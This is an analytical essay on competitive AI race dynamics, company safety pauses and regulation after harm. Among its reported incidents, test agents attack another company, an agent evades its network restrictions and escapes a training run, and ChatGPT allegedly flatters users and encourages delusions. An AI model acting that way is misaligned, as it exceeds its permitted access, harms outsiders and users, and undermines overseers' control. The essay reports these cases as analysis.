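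In Gan's model, each company chooses one level of research and keeps to it, so the companies can't respond to each other during the race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time and see what the other is doing. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. A disaster, which would end both companies' profits, can happen only while the more advanced company's AI is ahead of that knowledge. "Pacing" means the leader waits for both safety knowledge and its rival to catch up.

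The outcome depends on how the danger from racing compares with two cutoffs, a lower one of (1 − g)(α − β) and an upper one of (1 − g)α. Here α is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g is the speed of safety progress relative to the fastest possible development.

Suppose a year of development at full speed raises a company's profits by about 30% and lowers its rival's by about 20%, and safety knowledge advances half as fast as AI can. Suppose also that the annual risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety knowledge. If that risk is below about 5%, permanent pacing is not an equilibrium and the companies race. Between 5% and 15%, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. Above 15%, always racing is no longer an equilibrium,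 because even a brief pause by the leader avoids enough danger to be worthwhile.

A greater danger can therefore deter racing in Fudenberg and Koh's model but not in Tan's. The results differ because a leader who pauses in Fudenberg and Koh's model makes both companies safer, at least for a while, whereas a player who waits in Tan's changes only who causes the disaster. Fudenberg and Koh get their result while assuming that companies seek profit and care nothing about the rest of humanity. They note that pacing would be easier if companies also counted some of society's losses.

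Secrecy makes pacing harder. If companies see each other's models only after release, one can break an agreement to pace and build up a lead before its rival finds out. In the middle range of danger, companies can keep pacing only if this delay is short enough. At higher levels of danger, they can keep pacing however long the delay is, but they can also keep racing.

Transparency therefore helps in this model, whereas information increased the risk in *Racing to the Precipice*. Teams in that older model choose their safety level only once, so they can use what they learn about a rival to decide how much safety to sacrifice, but they can't use it to enforce an informal agreement.

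### An experiment with human players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a race of this kind. Of 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a company racing against one rival. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100 units, or the two split it if they were level.

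Players who won or tied could lose everything they had earned in the game if they had chosen Unsafe in any round. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely with a maximum of 90% than with 60%, and that attitudes to risk, which they measured beforehand, would affect people's choices. The data supported neither prediction. The group with a maximum of 10%, which they added later, behaved differently from the other two, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the difference.

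The researchers then looked for other patterns. Among players who had just chosen Safe and were in an average position, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of a player's lead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This second result is fragile because it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The effect of the rival's choice narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057) in the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance.

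These findings fit the idea that people take risks because their rivals do, but they don't prove it. Unlike in an AI race, an unsafe player endangered only their own earnings, so nobody could reason that a rival would cause the same disaster anyway. Players still took about as many risks when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. In the researchers' simplified version of the game, the best strategy at 90% was to start safely and then copy the rival, so many of the Unsafe choices in that group were probably bad for the players who made them.

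### A dilemma or a problem of trust

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would rather hold back together than race each other. It may instead be an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. The table gives an example of each game, with the payoffs to one company.

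| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 12 | 4 |
| Assurance game: hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Assurance game: race | 8 | 4 |

The two games differ only in the payoff from racing against a rival that holds back. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 12, so the company races even if it fully trusts its rival. In the assurance game it is 8, perhaps because racing creates a danger that outweighs the extra profit. The company then holds back if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Both companies could still end up racing, but only because they don't trust each other enough.

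Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield made the fullest case for cooperation in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes their description of the race to the bottom on safety as "a collective action problem". But they did not think that this made it inevitable. They listed five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

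- Each company trusts the others to cooperate.
- Mutual cooperation brings large benefits.
- A company that cooperates alone does not lose much.
- A company that breaks ranks does not gain much.
- Everyone does badly if nobody cooperates.

Even one of these changes can make a large difference. Suppose a company that holds back alone in the assurance game gets 3 instead of 0, because it receives part of its rival's profits. Holding back is then its better choice as long as it thinks there is more than a one-third chance that its rival will hold back too. Tan proposes sharing the prize for a similar reason. This change would not be enough in the prisoner's dilemma, because a company that races would still get 12 rather than 10 if its rival holds back, and 4 rather than 3 if its rival races.

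Askell, Brundage and Hadfield also suggested ways for companies to build trust, such as working together on shared safety problems and opening more of their work to outside scrutiny. Felstead also proposes joint testing, reports of accidents and near misses, and an agreement to pause if a model crosses a safety threshold. But companies fear breaking competition law, which normally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce. Felstead argues that this fear could discourage even legal cooperation, and he wants the US government to clarify what it allows.

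Katja Grace questioned the comparison with an arms race in *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 essay for *Time*. A country can win a traditional arms race by getting ahead, but the winner of an AI race might be the AI itself. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by walking carefully, but if one person sprints to get there first, the ice may break under the whole crowd. A selfish person may therefore do best by going slowly, even if someone else is hurrying. How far this applies to AI depends on how much extra time improves safety and how bad it is to come second.

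*Against Racing to AGI*, an essay on rivalry between states, likewise argues that "racing to AGI is not in anyone’s self-interest" because cooperation offers most of the benefits with much less risk. That makes restraint a better choice only if cooperation is possible. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which a prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game, with mutual restraint stable, once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes players who have not yet started racing.

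The experiment gives a little support to the more hopeful view. In any single round, Unsafe earned a player more than Safe, as racing does in a prisoner's dilemma, but players were less likely to choose it after their rival had played Safe. People who meet repeatedly may reward restraint even when exploiting it would bring an immediate gain. The experiment doesn't show whether company boards would do the same with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake.

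### What would tell the cases apart

Nobody can observe a company's payoffs directly, but several facts would help to show which kind of race it is in.

| Observable fact | Evidence that restraint could hold | Evidence that racing will continue |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a rival's delay | Companies slow down too | They use the delay to get ahead |
| Value of a head start | Customers soon switch to a better or safer product | The first company keeps most of the market |
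| Position of the runner-up | It still earns good profits | It goes bankrupt or loses its independence |
| Visibility of internal models | Outsiders learn of new abilities quickly | Companies can hide a large lead for months |
| Use of extra time | Safety researchers make measurable progress | A delay leaves the same problems unsolved |
| Number of capable companies | Few, with little prospect of newcomers | Many, so another replaces any that stops |

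Some of these facts can both increase and reduce the pressure to take risks. For example, if customers switch easily, a company has less to gain from a short lead, but it may also lose business quickly when it pauses. The most useful evidence would be a case where a company visibly slowed down even though this really hurt its business and others could have taken advantage of it.

Calls for regulation are much weaker evidence. In both games, two racing companies would be better off under a rule that made both hold back, so companies in either game might sincerely ask for one. In an assurance game, inspectors who could prove that everyone was complying might be enough to sustain the rule. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would still gain by breaking the rule, so there would also need to be penalties larger than that gain.

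## What AI companies have done when safety cost them time or money

A fair test of a company's restraint is whether it gave up sales, research time or part of its lead for safety while its rivals carried on. This test excludes promises that nobody has yet had to keep and rules that bind everyone equally. The sacrifice counts for more if the company chose it freely, since a company that has just caused an accident may have little choice but to stop.

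In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement on slowing AI development, 1,386 employees of companies that develop the most capable AI models wrote that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research.

### Promises that depend on rivals

No frontier company joined the pause proposed in the open letter of March 2023. Joining might have required little change to OpenAI's plans. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the following month that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Elon Musk signed the letter and then announced a new AI company, xAI, in July.

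Anthropic made a stronger promise in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. If a model's abilities got ahead of the safeguards, Anthropic would pause training until the safeguards caught up. The promise had narrow exceptions, but it did not depend on rivals making the same promise.

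In February 2026 Anthropic dropped it. The new version of the policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved the strictest safeguards into the second category. Anthropic promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and to at least match its competitors' safety efforts. According to *Time*, the company would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

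Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety research. It also said that tests could not yet show clearly when a model had become dangerous, and that governments had done less than it had hoped. These are serious arguments, and the race models give some support to the first. But Anthropic made the promise when keeping it seemed to require little sacrifice and withdrew it when that changed, which is a bad sign for anyone who relies on voluntary promises.

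Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since made a looser promise to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but adds in brackets that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that building AI safely was possible. The old policy tied a pause to test results and missing safeguards, while the new promise depends on what the company's leaders believe, which outsiders cannot check.

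In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception for competition to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

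The exception makes some sense for misuse. If a rival's model already helps people build weapons, refusing the same help may prevent little harm. It makes much less sense for misalignment, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own model safer to run. The exception only gives permission, but it would become evidence about OpenAI's conduct if the company used it, or visibly declined to use it when a rival's actions allowed it.

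### Models that companies held back

Anthropic made its clearest early sacrifice before the AI race intensified. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and became the best-known AI company in the world. In its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic explained that it had begun releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. This case passes the test, although nobody in 2022 knew how much the delay would cost, and the restraint lasted only until rivals had caught up.

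In a more recent case, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser. The company withheld the model from general sale and gave access to a group of technology companies and other organisations so that they could repair their systems first. It also offered them up to $100 million in free use.

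Anthropic gave up sales by doing this, while its competitors kept selling their models. But the cost is hard to estimate. The announcement was good publicity for the model's abilities, some of the chosen organisations were valuable customers, and offering a large model to everyone is expensive. Anthropic would also have faced much of the blame if criminals had used the model to attack hospitals or banks. For these reasons, a purely commercial company might have made the same decision.

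Withholding a model from customers also does little to slow the company. Anthropic could still use Mythos Preview internally, where a misaligned model can do damage too. Withholding it was therefore much better suited to preventing misuse than loss of control.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models twice in 2026. The first pause began in late July, after agents it was testing had attacked another company, and lasted two weeks. OpenAI disclosed the pause in August (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). The second pause came after another agent got around its network restrictions in September. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, quotes an OpenAI manager as saying that "all inference for our most capable models" would remain stopped until the company had strengthened its systems. Inference means running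 a model after training it, so this pause also interrupted research that used those models.

*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that the pause covered only internal development, while ChatGPT and the service for outside programmers ran as usual. OpenAI therefore kept its current income. But instead of resuming the training run in which the agent had escaped, it decided to start a new one with more safety measures, so the computing time spent on the old run was largely wasted.

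OpenAI has said that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). That is plausible, though OpenAI has published no figure. According to 北京商报, its rival Anthropic also slowed down, suspending non-essential training and moving about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work after incidents of its own. Both companies were reacting to their own failures, so their actions provide little evidence about whether one would slow down because the other had.

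These pauses are good evidence that a frontier company can stop quickly when something visibly goes wrong, but weaker evidence that it can anticipate problems. The first pause followed an attack on outsiders, and the improvements OpenAI made during it did not prevent the September escape.

### What Anthropic gave up in November 2026

On 30 November Amodei described several measures that were not direct responses to an accident. News reports conflated some of them, but they affect different parts of the business.

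In the best-known example, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic delayed it to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. It may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

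Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei wrote that the filters for detecting misuse "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models required, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The company separately limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it improved its monitoring. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to research how to make future models more capable.

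Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, such a delay could use up half of it.

A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and already planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages of training. Another reader replied that faking such a public claim would be risky because an employee could expose it. That makes an outright lie unlikely, but the pause could be real and still delay Anthropic's progress by less than six weeks.

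Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the company announced the delay, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. They had begun trading on 19 November, after a record offering that raised $81 billion (Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). One day's price is weak evidence of how investors saw the delay, especially as rumours about an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking had circulated over the weekend. If investors did welcome the delay, that supports the claim that safety pays, but it also makes the delay a weaker test of Anthropic's restraint, because a company needs no special restraint to do what its shareholders like.

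The staff Anthropic moved to safety work may be a more convincing sacrifice than a few weeks of computing time. Nolan reports that the company had already transferred dozens of technical employees indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. Good researchers are scarce, and they cannot easily do both jobs at once.

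### How much time the measures buy

A measure that is very costly to a company can still do little to delay dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate how long the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

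The estimate is so low because research continues during the six weeks. Anthropic's researchers can run experiments, improve the later stages of training and get help from the models they already have. When pretraining begins in January, they can use what they have learned, so the new model may be better than one started in November. They mainly lose the extra help that the new model would have given them if it had been ready sooner. Losing two or three days out of 42 is equivalent to doing research about 5% to 7% more slowly for six weeks.

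The 14-day wait could matter more, because it would apply again to every new frontier model. Gould and Bostock (2026) also used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate its effect, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). They also examined the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
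|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks to AI that can fully automate AI research, and 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all office work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait after each new model | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
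| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | About 2 months to AI that can fully automate AI research, and 3.5–5 months to AI that can do nearly all office work | Lifland |

The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but they come from the same forecasting model, so they are not independent. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide. His figures for the waits assume that companies observe the waits throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

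The mathematician Olle Häggström found the 14-day offer extremely small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough for extremely powerful AI. Even if all capability research stopped for 14 days after each one, the total delay would be 84 days, and the actual delay would be shorter because researchers can keep working with the previous model.

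Amodei's own standard is more demanding than any of these figures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock's estimate of 37 days for the 14-day wait is about a tenth of a year. Lifland thinks that even two years would probably not be enough, and that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and an agreement with China.

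But the pretraining delay was meant to do more than buy time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to stop a foreign government from stealing its next model, or to fix a fault in how it trains Claude, the benefit could be much larger than two or three days suggest. The forecasts do not count that benefit, and nobody outside the company can measure it yet.

### Offers to accept a common limit

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for all frontier companies to agree on limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it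 in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future.

To measure capability they suggest perplexity, an idea that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point the model gives a probability to the word, or part of a word, that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

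perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

A model that gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, the square root of 2 × 8. Better predictions lower the perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity that no company's model could go below without proof of its safeguards.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Companies also improve their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. This can make it much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting text. Kaplan thought a limit on perplexity would push companies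 towards more reinforcement learning, so they might still build dangerous models while staying within the limit.

Neither the proposal nor the reply passes the test, because neither cost much time or money. OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Companies in a race have good reason to ask for a common rule whether or not they would hold back on their own. Still, two competitors published comparable figures about their models within two weeks and argued in public about how to limit them. An agreement would need that kind of exchange, and there was little sign of it in 2023.

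### What outsiders concluded

Anthropic said that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a review of this claim on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

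METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic deserves credit for letting outsiders see unflattering material and publish a critical verdict. But the verdict counts against the argument that institutions will prevent a catastrophe. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, it will become unsafe as it improves, unless better safeguards arrive first. Progress is also getting faster. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic was advancing AI about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3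 to 3 times being unsurprising.

Other critics were harsher. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement that called the company "not a safe AI company". The organisers accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and cited the promise it had dropped in February. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including safety researchers, people who want AI to advance faster, and Steven Pinker, who had once thought "Don't build one" was a sufficient answer to the danger.

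The signatories are right about the abandoned promise, but a list of signatures is not evidence of how a company behaves, and people with such different views probably signed for different reasons. Nolan presents the waiting periods in Amodei's essay of 30 November as partly an answer to concerns like theirs. In the essay, Amodei also defended Anthropic's record, writing that it had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He argued that its example raises standards elsewhere, because when recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a safety practice, those companies become more interested in adopting it.

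That mechanism is believable for practices that take little time or money, but less so for long delays, which a rival can exploit. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, sometimes does not, and sometimes is forced into a decision by pressures that outsiders cannot see.

### When more is at stake

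| Case | Real cost to the company? | Freely chosen? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back the first Claude, 2022 | Yes, and large in hindsight | Yes |
| Proposed pause, 2023 | None, because nobody joined | |
| Anthropic limits Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Some lost sales, partly offset by publicity | Yes |
| OpenAI pauses training, July and September 2026 | Yes, of unknown size | Only after incidents |
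| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | Probably, up to six weeks | Yes |
| OpenAI proposes common limits, November 2026 | Very little so far | Yes |

Frontier companies do sometimes give up time or money for safety. But the known delays since 2023 have lasted weeks, and no company is known to have given up a lead permanently, so we can't safely infer that one would delay for years. In November, Lifland and his colleagues all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. A six-week delay at that point could be a much greater sacrifice than in 2026, because a six-week lead could matter far more.

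Greater danger could also make restraint easier. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley, explained why a company that fears catastrophe might still refuse to stop alone. Suppose its leaders think that things will go well with a probability of 80% if they build the most powerful AI first, but only 60% if a rival does. Stopping alone then looks like a mistake. Now add the possibility that rivals would stop too, and suppose that this would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%. If q is the probability that they follow, stopping is better when

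0.95q + 0.60(1 − q) > 0.80

which means that q must be more than about 57%. If the leaders became more worried and changed the first two figures to 50% and 30%, they would need only about a 31% chance that rivals would follow. The comparison leaves out money, which would push the other way.

It also depends on the leaders believing that their own company is safer, which is the belief behind Tan's "saviour premium". A delay that a rival can verify slows such a race more than a statement of concern does, because it gives the rival a reason to raise its estimate of q.

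In January Anthropic will have to decide whether its safety and security are good enough to begin pretraining. If it extended the delay while a competitor sold a better model, it would pass a harder test than any frontier company has passed since 2023.

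## Whether regulation that follows harm comes soon enough

OpenAI paused training only after its agents had attacked another company or got around their restrictions. Governments also often act after harm has occurred, and the argument that regulation will follow visible but survivable harm relies on this pattern. But the delay between harm and regulation has ranged from a few weeks to most of a century.

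### How a disaster becomes a law

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis that pushes a problem up the political agenda. In his account, policy changes when three things come together: a problem that has people's attention, a remedy already worked out, and a political mood that favours action. In *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) tested the idea on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a potential focusing event as sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of harm to come. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time.

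Typically, a harmful event draws attention, people argue about who or what was to blame, advocates offer a remedy, and legislators act before attention fades. The response to the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska followed this pattern closely. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spills for fourteen years, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that many disasters lead to no serious policy response, and nobody can tell beforehand which ones will. A single event tends not to be enough, and governments are more likely to act after repeated experience of a problem. School shootings attract enormous attention but seldom change the law, because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. When legislators do act, they may only give more money to existing programmes.

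### Weeks, months or a century

In 1937 an American company wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that had been used safely as a tablet and a powder. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the company tested the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its safety, which the law did not require it to test. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

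Reports of the deaths reached the American Medical Association on 11 October. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then sent out almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists, who with local officials recovered nearly 98% of the 240 gallons. The FDA had the authority to do this only because the company had called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. If the label had said "solution", the sale would have been legal. President Roosevelt signed a new drug law on 25 June 1938, after the bill had been stalled in Congress for five years, according to the FDA.

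Regulators responded much faster to the Flash Crash. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, then recovered to close 348 points down. Exchanges cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *SEC Approves, Extends New Circuit Breakers* (2010). Five weeks later the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, approved "circuit breakers" that pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves by 10% within five minutes. The exchanges had proposed the rules, and the SEC needed no new law to approve them. But the SEC (2010) noted that older circuit breakers, designed to halt the whole market, had not triggered on 6 May. Two years later it approved another mechanism to replace the 2010 circuit breakers, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves Rules Related to 'Flash Crash'* (2012).

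Leaded petrol took far longer to phase out. NDTV's *Leaded Petrol Use Eradicated Globally, Will Prevent 1.2 Million Premature Deaths* (2021) dates the first concerns to 1924. Algeria, the last country to sell it, used up its supplies in July 2021.

| Case | Early warning | Response | Delay | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir sulfanilamide | October 1937 | New drug law, June 1938 | 8½ months | More than 100 deaths |
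| Flash Crash | May 2010 | Circuit breakers, June 2010 | 5 weeks | Nearly 21,000 cancelled trades |
| Leaded petrol | 1924 | Last country stops, July 2021 | About 97 years | No exact count, but the UN expects its end to prevent over 1.2 million early deaths |

The length of each delay depends on when one starts and stops counting. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, so its own delay was about fifty years. The delay in the drug case looks longer if one counts from the start of the debate in Congress. Other drugs were killing and blinding people during those years. In 1937 the head of the FDA complained that one of them, dinitrophenol, was still doing so.

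These cases suggest five conditions for learning from harm:

- People can see the harm.
- They can trace it to its cause.
- It happens repeatedly.
- Society survives it and can still act.
- Somebody identifiable is responsible, and the authorities can make them stop.

Lead from exhaust failed the second condition for decades because it harmed people gradually and nobody could point to a particular victim. Repetition seems to matter less when a regulator already has the power to act and a remedy available, since regulators acted after the Flash Crash, which was a single event.

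An existential catastrophe fails the fourth condition by definition. Regulation that follows harm can therefore prevent one only if a smaller harm comes first and leads to rules that also cover the larger danger. The 1938 law went beyond banning one solvent and required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Ballentine credits it with sparing the United States a disaster like the one in Germany and England about 25 years later, when the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects.

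### Self-driving cars and deepfakes

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 75 incidents involving self-driving cars with 296 involving deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI). The data came from a public database that relies on news reports. After fatal crashes in 2016 and 2018, incidents with self-driving cars rose and then returned to their usual level within six to twelve months. Adjusted for media attention and the spread of the software, deepfake incidents rose above their earlier level in March 2022 and stayed above it for the remaining 43 months of the study.

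Abraham and colleagues attribute the contrast to who controls the technology. A few companies run self-driving cars under government permits, so "when a regulator called, someone answered". Uber suspended its tests within days of the 2018 death. Thousands of people already had deepfake software before any authority took an interest, and nobody can withdraw it.

They also compared the level of risk before and after particular events. The table gives the change in standard deviations, which measure how much the level usually varies.

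| Event | Change in risk | Statistically significant after correction for multiple tests? |
|---|---|---|
| 17 events involving self-driving cars | Rises and falls | None |
| TikTok's deepfake policy, August 2020 | −1.78 | Yes |
| Facebook's contest to detect deepfakes, December 2019 | +1.77 | Yes |
| Early laws and platform bans, around January 2020 | +1.00 | Yes |
| Technical standards and the proposed EU AI Act, around January 2022 | +1.12 | Yes |
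| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, November 2023 | +0.44 | No |
| EU AI Act enters into force, August 2024 | +0.29 | No |
| Global governance measures, around October 2023 | +0.26 | No |
| Labels on platforms, around March 2024 | −0.16 | No |

The statistics support the explanation less well than the case histories do. No crash, regulation or company decision had a significant effect on self-driving incidents. Abraham and colleagues suggest that companies reacted so fast that the six months after a crash included both the shock and the recovery. That is plausible, but if they are right, the test could not confirm that the reaction worked.

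TikTok's policy is the only measure with a significant benefit, and this result looks fragile. The database recorded only about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month in the three months after the policy, or roughly one in total, so a single extra report could have changed the result. The significant increases probably reflect an existing trend. The EU AI Act could hardly have reduced deepfakes in its first three months, because most of its obligations did not yet apply.

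News reports are also a poor measure of danger. When the self-driving company Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, the number of incidents reported in the news rose because of the publicity, while official records show its collisions fell almost to zero.

Frontier models resemble both technologies. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, as Uber stopped its cars. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the company can't switch off their copies. Regulation after harm is therefore more promising for models that run only on a company's servers, provided they haven't copied themselves elsewhere.

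### Harm to people who use chatbots

Chatbots are already a test of how quickly the law responds to AI. In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI. His mother sued the company that October. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires companies that offer AI companions to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. California passed a similar law in October 2025, about twenty months after the boy's death, with extra protections for children.

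Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse the company of claiming that ChatGPT was safe when it was not, especially for children. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also say that OpenAI used flattery and imitations of human emotion to make people dependent on ChatGPT. Four individuals also sued OpenAI on 14 October, and lawyers had filed a proposed class action over children's data the day before.

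*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that seven of the eight states have Republican attorneys general, although Republican politicians are often sceptical of regulation. It also reports that OpenAI had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and that the company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

These are allegations, and the courts may take years to decide them. The states are following their earlier campaign against Meta over harm to children on social media. Forty-two attorneys general sued Meta in 2023, and the company settled in August 2026, for $18 billion according to Levy (2026) in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. The settlement could make other companies more careful, but teenagers had been using social media for well over a decade by the time Meta settled.

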